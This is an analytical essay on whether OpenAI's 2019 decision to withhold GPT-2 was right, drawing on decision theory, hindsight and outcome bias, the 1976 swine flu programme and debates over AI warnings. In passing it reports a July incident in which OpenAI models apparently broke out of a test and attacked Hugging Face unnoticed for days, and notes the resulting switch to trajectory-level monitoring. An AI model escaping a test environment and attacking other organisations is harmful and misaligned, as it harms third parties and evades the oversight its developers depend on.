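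The marketing theory is harder to apply to OpenAI's July incident, in which its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, heard that theory from users of the social network Bluesky. In *A big week for AI denialism*, he called it ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, had not noticed for several days and now had law enforcement involved.

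The order of events supports Newton. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face had also already suspected an AI agent, so OpenAI can't have invented the attack for publicity. OpenAI could still have described the failure in a way that made its models sound impressive, which Newton acknowledged was a slightly stronger version of the argument. He doubted that sounding impressive would make up for the damage of having a model that might attack other companies.

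### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Some critics extend the argument from developers to everyone who worries about AI. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who is worried about AI herself, found the charge fairly weak in an essay and doubted that people were discounting the warnings as much as Roose implied.

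She asked people on Twitter for an example of a specific AI catastrophe prediction that had proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard. She admitted that the search was limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and her followers tended to agree with her.

Several people suggested GPT-2, which she thought was the easiest accusation to answer. OpenAI had delayed the model over misinformation and similar misuse, not because it might kill everyone, and she thought studying the problem first was sensible. This is a good defence of people who warn about human extinction, but it helps OpenAI less, because critics can still say its warning about misinformation was overdone.

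Hastings-Woodhouse conceded some mistakes. The Future Society, a policy group, had proposed strict rules for AI models that it thought could threaten human existence if their goals went badly wrong. The category began at 10²³ calculations during training, although developers had already released models above that level without disaster. She considered this a policy proposal rather than a failed prediction, but thought it contributed to the impression of crying wolf. She had also heard, but couldn't verify, that a protest group called StopAI had claimed any model above the same level risked causing extinction.

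She was torn about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who refuses to say when he expects a catastrophe. She understood why people found this suspicious, because no one can show that a prediction without a date has failed. She set a deadline herself, writing that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say that safety advocates like her have cried wolf.

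Her distinction between a proposal and a prediction is correct, but listeners may not make it. Someone who hears an organisation demand strict controls on a model, and then sees the model do no harm, may trust that organisation less even if it never predicted a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that advocates emphasise their uncertainty and present their proposals as guarding against a possibility. OpenAI had done roughly that in February 2019, but most headlines left out the uncertainty.

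### What would show a loss of belief?

Sceptics might cite the GPT-2 episode because it changed their minds, or because it is a convenient example of something they already believed. To tell the difference, researchers would need to find out what people would have believed without it.

Researchers could test whether the GPT-2 episode makes people doubt later AI warnings by giving everyone the same new warning, but first having a random half read a short account of the episode. If that half believed the warning less, the reminder must have caused the difference. A third group could read only the "too dangerous to release" headlines, which would show how much of the lost belief came from press coverage. Each group would need about 1,500 people to give the researchers a good chance of detecting a fall in belief from 60% to 55%.

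Ordinary polls are a poor way to measure whether the GPT-2 episode made people doubt later warnings. People might trust AI companies less because of job losses, scams or the companies' treatment of artists. The episode's effect on the general public is also probably too small for a poll to detect. Suppose one person in 20 remembers it, and that remembering it makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe a new warning. Average belief would then fall by only half a point.

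Many sceptics would probably doubt the warnings even without the GPT-2 episode, judging by the reasons they give. The Bluesky users Newton quoted argued that the Hugging Face attack was a sales pitch, that a program can't have intentions, or that the models had merely learned from science fiction and hacker stories. None of them mentioned GPT-2. Sacks's criticism didn't rest on it either. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that a post by Clark provoked Sacks to accuse Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" in October 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that the idea that AI safety is just a commercial tactic is convenient for people who want AI development to go faster.

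Some sceptics may be impossible to persuade. AbuAssar (2026) started another Hacker News discussion, *GPT-2*, on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. One user argued that caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generators would do, than it was with Mythos. Another asked what kind of warning from an AI company would look genuine, and a third thought such a warning was almost impossible. GPT-2 can't have made much difference to how people like that received the Mythos warning, since they would have rejected it regardless of the company's record.

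### Who acted on the warnings of 2026?

People's actions are better evidence of belief than their comments, particularly when acting means giving something up. The Trump administration started out dismissive of AI warnings but later took substantial action. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a growing number of officials and federal agencies had come to share worries that Sacks once attributed to a "doomer industrial complex". Newton writes that the administration made AI companies limit their models' cyber abilities before it allowed their release. In June it also imposed the order that took Fable 5 offline, based on evidence that Anthropic considered minor. Officials seemed more alarmed than the developer at that point.

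Because of the limits, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself in July and had to turn to Chinese ones. Nvidia then organised an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open tools for cyber defence. Newton considered it mostly a lobbying effort for open models, which is probably right. The alliance's members could believe that AI attacks were dangerous and still reject the developers' preference for restricting access.

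Many large companies, including Google, had joined Anthropic's Glasswing programme to use Mythos on their own software. LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*, a Greek article, took this as a sign that the threat was real, especially since Google competes with Anthropic. But Mythos was free to use at first, and joining gave the companies early access to a powerful tool they might have wanted whether or not they believed the warning. It would be stronger evidence if they stayed after the free use ended, since Anthropic planned to charge them five times the price of its earlier model, Opus.

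Repairs such as Mozilla's are stronger evidence. Many open-source maintainers had been slower to fix the flaws Anthropic reported, but more likely from lack of time than from disbelief.

Journalists took the July incident seriously too. Newport, who was sceptical of the coverage, collected some of it in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* The Wall Street Journal wrote of "cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI for years. The GPT-2 episode may have hurt the credibility of such warnings, but newspapers still printed them.

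All this makes a large loss of belief unlikely, at least among the officials and companies that mattered most in 2026, but a smaller one is possible. They might have acted even sooner if nobody had remembered GPT-2. Many of them could also test Mythos or see the flaws for themselves, so they had less need to trust Anthropic.

A rough calculation shows how much such evidence helps. Suppose that remembering GPT-2 lowers a listener's initial belief in a new warning from 40% to 25%, and that an independent test then gives a result ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. Belief should rise to 77% in a listener who remembers GPT-2 and to 87% in one who has never heard of it, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. A result 100 times as likely would shrink it to less than two points. A poor reputation therefore matters most for a warning that outsiders can't check, such as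 OpenAI's account of why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whose credibility is at stake?

OpenAI made the GPT-2 announcement, so any loss of credibility should fall mainly on OpenAI and the people who wrote the announcement. Marcus has some reason to hold it against Amodei and Clark at their new company, Anthropic, though Clark has since publicly examined what OpenAI got wrong. Anthropic's later conduct, such as the hidden limits it placed on AI research in Fable 5, is more relevant than the GPT-2 announcement to whether people should believe Anthropic.

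Many critics treat AI developers as a group. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the latest warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) adds that she thinks the companies are drawing attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. After the government's action against Fable 5, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that the leading AI laboratories had created a climate of fear and mistrust. Asianet Newsable's *Chamath Palihapitiya says frontier AI labs created a total f-ing mess* reports that he expected large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to benefit. His remark about mistrust is the most direct claim that warnings have reduced trust in developers, but it is one investor's opinion about their behaviour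 in general.

Independent researchers should have lost the least credibility. Many of them had doubted OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 from the start, so the outcome arguably counts in their favour. They can also draw conclusions from a company's statement without trusting the company. After the July attack, OpenAI announced that it had begun monitoring everything an agent does during a task, rather than judging each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School saw what this revealed about the earlier safeguards. He told Scientific American that his reaction was, "Oh, so you didn't have trajectory-level monitoring before".

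But researchers depend on developers for information and access. An expert quoted in another Scientific American article (2026) suspected that some companies would have been less open about the incident than OpenAI and Hugging Face, and thought independent safety research was becoming more important. Outsiders often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, as the Cornell team did with GPT-2. People who think developers use warnings as advertising may reasonably wonder how freely these researchers can disagree with the developers.

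## Can a precaution that proves unnecessary still have been right?

A precaution can have been right even if the danger never came, as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down. The person who takes it has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. Judging that choice ex ante means using only what the person knew or could have found out at the time, while judging it ex post means also using what happened afterwards.

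A precaution can also fail the ex ante standard. If the danger was too unlikely, given what was known at the time, to justify the precaution's drawbacks, then the precaution was wrong even if disaster followed.

### Best on the evidence or best in fact?

Some philosophers hold that people ought to do whatever would in fact have the best results, even if they have no way of knowing what that is. G. E. Moore defended a version of this view in *Ethics* (1912). It implies that an unnecessary precaution was the wrong choice, though the person who made it may deserve no blame. Others hold that people ought to do what is best on the evidence they have.

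Frank Jackson gave a well-known argument for the second view in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will partly relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Many precautions are like drug A, because the people who take them think doing nothing will probably turn out to have been better.

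Moore's side can reply that the doctor would want advice from a colleague who knew that B was the cure. The colleague would tell her to prescribe B, which suggests that her question was about the facts all along. Jackson's side can answer that the colleague has given her new evidence, so B is now best on the evidence too.

The two sides would often give the same practical advice, since both want the doctor to prescribe A until she learns more. But nobody can follow an instruction to take only the precautions that will prove necessary, so the evidence view is more useful for judging a decision made under uncertainty. The relevant evidence must include what the person could reasonably have obtained, because someone who ignores an easy and obvious test can't use the resulting ignorance as a defence.

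### Luck and blame

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the related problem of moral luck famous in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver neglects to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver might be just as careless but hit no one. Most people blame the first driver much more, although neither controlled whether a child ran into the road.

Suppose two governors evacuate their coasts on equally good forecasts, and the storm hits only one coast. One evacuation saves lives and the other only disrupts traffic, but both governors made the same decision for the same reasons.

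Some philosophers think the governors deserve the same praise or blame, and that we treat them differently because we usually have to guess from what happened how careful people were. Others accept that luck affects what people are responsible for. It helps to separate the quality of a decision from what the decision-maker owes afterwards. A government might owe compensation to people injured by a vaccine, even if it was right to offer the vaccine.

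### How knowing the result changes the verdict

Once people know how a decision turned out, they find it hard to judge it by what was known beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this. In the first, students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. One group did not know what had happened. The other four each read that a different outcome was the true one, so three had false information.

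Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Telling students to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, they had to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. In the third, they guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

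This hindsight bias may be weaker than Fischhoff's experiments suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is a perfect link. FORRT's online record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 people, and two failures.

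People may judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

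Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes. The two groups' ratings still differed by a large margin, 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Outcome bias therefore has firmer support than hindsight bias, at least for decisions like this one.

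Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the case of an unnecessary precaution. A man chose $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300, and students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. They gave it 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he had made the same cautious choice each time.

The bias also affected whom students trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate, who could not know which card would come up, choose between decks of cards for both of them. When the classmate first chose a deck with an unknown mix of colours and won, 13 students became more willing and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

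### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey thought results could sometimes help people judge a decision. Their students knew everything the decider knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its result. Outsiders rarely know that much about a real decision, so if a bridge collapses, it is reasonable for them to suspect the engineers before seeing their calculations. Baron and Hershey thought results were especially useful when the deciders had a motive to mislead people about what they had known, as a company or a government department might.

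Results can also improve later estimates. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets two of each colour. They should estimate a 50% chance that the next ball will be blue. If it is, their estimate for the following draw should rise, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. But 50% was still the right estimate before the fifth draw.

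A single unnecessary precaution, like a single false alarm, is weak evidence of bad judgement, but a long run of them can be strong evidence.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

An ex ante judgement needs some way to compare the danger with the cost of the precaution. Let p be the chance of the harm, L the loss it would cause, and e the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. C is the direct cost of the precaution. K is the credibility cost, the damage done if people believe later warnings less because this one came to nothing. The precaution is worth taking if:

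p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × K

The left side is the loss that the precaution would prevent on average. On the right, the decider bears C whatever happens, but bears K only if the harm was never coming, which has probability 1 − p.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 1, in any unit of value, and e is 0.2. If the credibility cost K is 0, the rule becomes 20p > 1, so the precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 5%. If K is 1, the rule becomes 20p > 1 + (1 − p), and the threshold rises to about 9.5%.

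K may also fall due when the precaution works, because people see no harm and assume there was no danger (the preparedness paradox). Suppose e is 0.2 because the precaution has a one-in-five chance of preventing the whole harm. K is then due with a chance of 1 − p + (p × e), which raises the threshold slightly:

| Credibility cost (K) | Threshold if K is due only when there was no danger | Threshold if K is also due when the precaution works |
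|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 37% | 39% |

The size of K matters much more than its exact timing. K can be roughly estimated as the extra harm to expect in a later emergency because people believe warnings less. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a later danger that would cause a loss of 1,000, and that people could prevent half of the loss by heeding a warning. If the earlier false alarm makes the response to that warning 2% less effective, K is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1. Research on weather warnings gives only a rough idea of how much the response might weaken.

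How well the precaution works matters just as much. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss and K is 1, the threshold is about 18%. The rule also leaves out the trust a warner loses by staying silent before a real disaster. Including it would lower the threshold.

These thresholds are far below the level of proof scientists usually want before they announce a discovery. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, accepts that researchers in pure science should mainly avoid false positives, or claims of an effect that isn't there. But she thinks which error to avoid depends largely on whether the science affects people's welfare. A 10% chance that a bridge will fall is a good reason to close it, even though it is poor support for a published claim that the bridge will fall.

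Hindsight bias can make a justified precaution seem to fail this test. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds. If a harm had a 10% chance and did not happen, doubling the nine-to-one odds against it would make the chance look like about 5%. With a threshold of 9.5%, a precaution justified at 10% would then look like a mistake. The real distortion would probably be smaller, because Fischhoff found that unlikely outcomes shifted people's estimates most, and in this example the likelier outcome, no harm, occurred.

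### What is waiting worth?

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but it may be better to wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting is especially valuable when a step can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't easily restore a valley it has flooded.

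Suppose there is a 20% chance that a valley contains an irreplaceable species. A dam there would bring a gain of 20 if the species is absent, but a loss of 60 if it is present. Building now is worth (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 60), or 4 on average, which is better than never building. But if a year's survey would show for certain whether the species is there, the government could wait and build only if it is absent. That is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16. If the year's delay reduces that by 2, waiting is worth 14.

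In this example, the survey has a four in five chance of finding nothing, and critics could then say that the government had wasted a year. They would be right that the precaution had proved unnecessary, but the decision to take it would still have been correct.

Waiting is only worth this much if it brings useful information. If the survey could reveal nothing, the government would face the same choice a year later and would have lost 2. The argument also depends on waiting keeping both options open. If a danger can spread in the meantime, the delay may be impossible to undo.

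### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American government faced both problems in early 1976, when about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* notes that the illness at Fort Dix was reportedly mild, apart from one or two deaths.

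Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* why officials were worried. Every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic, and new strains typically appeared at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next. Popular theories about flu cycles also suggested that a pandemic was due.

Officials had little time because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the industry usually slaughtered the roosters at that point and would then have needed several months to resume production. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed vaccinating everyone, so he was defending his own decision. The CDC argued in its proposal that the government "can tolerate unnecessary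 health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

President Ford accepted the plan in March and asked Congress for $135 million. The programme vaccinated 40 to 45 million people, depending on the source, but the flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials stopped the programme in December, after ten weeks, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

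A rough calculation suggests that the spending was reasonable in March. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1957 flu pandemic in the United States at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% to 7%. Lawsuits and other expenses later brought the total to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to between 6% and 12%. Officials had good reason to think the chance was at least that high.

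The officials behind the swine flu vaccination program could have foreseen some of its legal costs. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. Someone in the Surgeon General's office sent the proposal back with the note "This is not a problem." The manufacturers later refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims against them. Sencer and Millar think this made the public suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine.

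The proposal's comparison of money with lives also left out the loss of credibility. A summary of the official review, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, mentions a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. Nobody seems to have quantified this damage, so it is hard to say whether including it would have changed the calculation.

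The best criticism is that the government treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have kept doses ready for later use while delaying injections, which could not be undone.

Sencer rejected stockpiling because he thought the flu would spread faster than health workers could deliver the doses. In 1957, they had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, also opposed stockpiling. Decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended his position as based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. The programme's speed partly supports them, because it vaccinated less than a quarter of the population in ten weeks.

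But injections did not begin until about October, and by then there was more evidence. British researchers had deliberately infected six volunteers, and only four developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease, and no one had found the new strain spreading outside Fort Dix. The March decision to make the vaccine looks right on the evidence available then, but the decision to start mass injections in October is much harder to defend. Sencer and Millar themselves wrote that the decision to begin immunisation deserved "serious question and debate".

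### How common are unnecessary precautions?

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against serious dangers before science has proved them, say it leads to many needless rules. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this by collecting 88 cases that critics and other writers had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the danger and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger did not exist. Hansen and Tickner defined high confidence as 67% or more.

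Only four cases passed:

- the swine flu programme
- a 1977 decision to put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- official reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, as far as consumers' health was concerned

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were ruled out as unnecessary precautions for other reasons, for example because the government had never acted.

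Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had classified many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and claimed statistical links as proof of cause. Cox argued that such criteria could hide even a large number of false positives.

The figure of four in 88 also doesn't measure how often precautions prove unnecessary, because Hansen and colleagues started with a list of complaints rather than a representative sample of precautions. The study is better evidence that people often call a precaution needless before anyone has established that it was.

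Its definition also excludes some costly false alarms. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. A company's voluntary precaution wouldn't count either. Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives were not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, but their evidence can't support a conclusion that strong.

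The four genuine cases show that a mistaken precaution can still be reasonable. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and Hansen and Tickner point out that nobody in 1977 could have known that the mechanism would prove irrelevant to humans. They also thought the harm from a false positive depended on the available alternatives. Limits on food irradiation, for example, had little effect on consumers because manufacturers could make food safer through better hygiene.

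## Was withholding GPT-2 right on what was known in February 2019?

OpenAI had good reason in February 2019 to suspect that people would misuse GPT-2, but it had done little to find out how likely or harmful misuse would be. A short delay was only narrowly defensible on that evidence, because others could easily replicate the model. The public warning is harder to defend, since OpenAI could have tested its fears first. The best reason for the decision was its value as a rehearsal, which did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

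### What did OpenAI know?

Researchers had only recently begun to treat the deliberate misuse of AI as a separate problem. Shevlane found no use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" before 2016, when the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow called such misuse the most important issue in AI safety. The examples Goodfellow could give were minor, such as programs that solved CAPTCHAs.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that OpenAI staff helped write, warned that open publication gives malicious people more powerful tools. It also said researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, and that limiting their spread would probably be difficult. OpenAI therefore knew that withholding a model might be wise but might not work.

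The political climate made the danger easy to believe. One OpenAI employee reminded Shevlane of the misinformation on Facebook around the American elections of 2016 and 2018, and GPT-2 readily wrote stories about things that had never happened. Howard noted that American intelligence agencies had extensively documented foreign disinformation campaigns. It was therefore clear that someone might want a tool like GPT-2. But those campaigns had run without one, so they were also evidence that human writers were enough for propagandists.

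OpenAI had early signs that language models kept improving as they grew. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and Clark recalls that the technical paper showed jumps in ability from the smallest to the largest. OpenAI predicted in its February post that more computing power and data would bring further gains. This trend was a good reason to worry about GPT-2's successors, but only weak evidence that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

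The biggest gap was in evidence about misuse, because the staff had judged GPT-2 mainly by reading its output. Cameron told Shevlane that when staff shared samples with each other, they were careful not to pick the best ones and noted which attempt each came from. Their alarm was therefore based on a fairer picture of the model's writing than critics might have assumed. But reading samples can't show whether GPT-2 would help a spammer earn more money or a propagandist persuade more people.

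Clark has since made this criticism himself. "Strong claims demand strong evidence," he wrote in 2024, adding that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its claims about each misuse, which made its reasoning harder to trust. He made an exception for fake news, because OpenAI had a study comparing synthetic articles with real ones. He was probably thinking of the Cornell surveys, but those came months after the announcement and can't justify what OpenAI claimed in February.

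Clark wrote with five years' hindsight, but his criticism also holds on what was known at the time, because OpenAI could have run some experiments before announcing the model. People were already urging it not to release GPT-2 before the elections of November 2018, more than three months before the announcement. Early tests would have underestimated the model, which was still improving that winter, but there was time for a small survey or a trial with a few spam filters. In April 2019 a colleague alarmed Cameron by pointing out that they were still "nowhere near where we need to be" on the research they needed to make good decisions.

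### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI later gave a different explanation for its caution. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in early March 2025, says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a developer can prepare only by practising, which means treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. By 2025 it expected gradual progress and thought a developer should make the next system safe by learning from how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

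In posts on X, Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He asked which part of the GPT-2 decision had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and answered, "None of it." He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

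The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage on the motive. In its February post, OpenAI doesn't mention AGI. It describes spam and fake news, and expects models to improve with more computing power and data, which suggests fairly gradual progress. Cameron wanted to change publishing habits early because progress was already rapid and would get faster.

OpenAI's later account is right that some of the caution was practice for later systems. Cameron called the decision partly symbolic, and another member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, also saw "some symbolism" in it. But a developer can want practice without expecting a sudden leap.

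Brundage overstates how closely the release matched OpenAI's later approach. In February OpenAI had no public plan to release the larger versions. It also could not cut off access to the versions it had published, unlike a developer that runs a model on its own servers.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz overlooks the same difference when he writes that OpenAI tested whether GPT-2 was harmful while keeping the ability to turn it off. His main argument doesn't depend on this claim. He argues that critics had demanded the full model at once, when nobody understood what the effects might be. "The concerns look silly now," he writes, "but that's hindsight."

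Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's passage about GPT-2 as saying that the company "didn't release the model", but the passage on OpenAI's website now says it "initially didn't release" it. OpenAI may have corrected the passage after publishing it, which would have addressed a small part of Brundage's complaint.

Brundage had helped to design the GPT-2 policy and OpenAI was explaining why it now released models more readily, so both had something to defend. His larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone who wanted to delay a model would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI did not go that far, since it wrote in the same post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. But using GPT-2 as the example of excessive caution encourages the attitude Brundage feared. Robert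 Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI had not shown its new standards were better than the old ones.

In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its rules for assessing dangerous models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that it no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI had six more years of evidence by then, so the change doesn't show that its concern was unreasonable in 2019. The dispute over motives doesn't settle whether the decision was right either, because the reasons OpenAI published could still have been good enough even if some staff were wrong about AGI.

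### Putting ranges into the decision rule

The rule introduced earlier was p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × K. For GPT-2, p is the chance that an immediate release would lead to serious harm (L), and e is the share of that harm a delay would prevent. C is the delay's direct cost, and K is its credibility cost.

OpenAI considered most of these things, though without numbers. In May 2019 it listed the factors behind its release of the 345M version, which included how easily people could use each version, how much human help the model needed, how soon others might replicate it, signs of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. It did not list loss of credibility.

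Nobody in February 2019 could have put a single reliable number on p. Propagandists and spammers existed, and GPT-2 wrote better than anything they could download. But it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects, and Rao had argued that the quality of the prose rarely limited such people. A range of 5% to 30% seems fair, but it is only a judgement.

The share of harm that withholding GPT-2 would prevent depended on how soon others would replicate the model. Suppose the harm would have been spread evenly over two years, after which better models would have made GPT-2 obsolete. A two-month delay, about the shortest Howard expected, would prevent roughly 8% of the harm, and a six-month delay would prevent 25%. If half the harm came from governments and others who could train their own model, the figures would fall to about 4% and 13%.

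The table shows how high p must be to justify the delay if L is 100 and C is 1.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | No credibility cost (K = 0) | Small credibility cost (K = 1) | Larger credibility cost (K = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 9.5% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 33% | 60% |

When K is 1, halving e from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the threshold, but both thresholds are within the plausible range for p, so reasonable people could have disagreed about the delay. If e was only 0.05, the delay would have been hard to justify unless it did almost no damage to credibility.

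The thresholds also depend on the direct cost of withholding, C. Researchers lost the use of the full model for some months, but they still had the small version and the paper. If C were 0.2 instead of 1, the thresholds in the middle column would fall to about 6%, 11% and 20%.

The rule also leaves out anything OpenAI could learn by waiting. With e at 0.1 and both costs at 1, valuing that knowledge at 0.5 would lower the threshold from 18% to 14%. But waiting would be worth that much only if OpenAI used the time for research, and in February it promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months.

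### Was the delay right?

Brundage defended the delay at the time by arguing that a mistaken delay was much easier to correct than a mistaken release. GPT-2 had surprised OpenAI's staff, and they had no good estimate of what people would do with it. Mowshowitz adds that people who refuse to respond "too early" to a rapidly improving technology will respond too late, since its effects become visible only after they have begun.

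The case against withholding GPT-2 is Howard's objection that the delay would hinder small groups of defenders more than a foreign power. The day after the announcement, he also showed that there were many cheap ways to get a similar model. A patient group could buy eight graphics processors and train one in about ten months for roughly $20,000. Amazon gave startups up to $100,000 in computing credits. This evidence suggests that e was towards the low end of the range, and OpenAI could have learned all of it before deciding.

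Howard was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously, but when it came to whether OpenAI should release it, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He reasoned that releasing the model would make the misuse happen sooner, while withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

A delay of a few months was still slightly the better choice, because waiting did little direct harm and the possible harm from release was poorly understood. That judgement would change if the true chance of serious misuse was near 5% or if delay seriously held back research on defences. Many people read the February post as an indefinite refusal, which the same evidence could not justify. OpenAI should have set a date for deciding whether to release the model, with the option to extend the delay if it found something alarming.

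### Was the public warning right?

The warning needed a stronger justification than the delay because the warning did most of the damage to OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI could have withheld the weights without briefing journalists about possible misuse. The staff also expected a bad reception. Cameron told Shevlane that they "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out".

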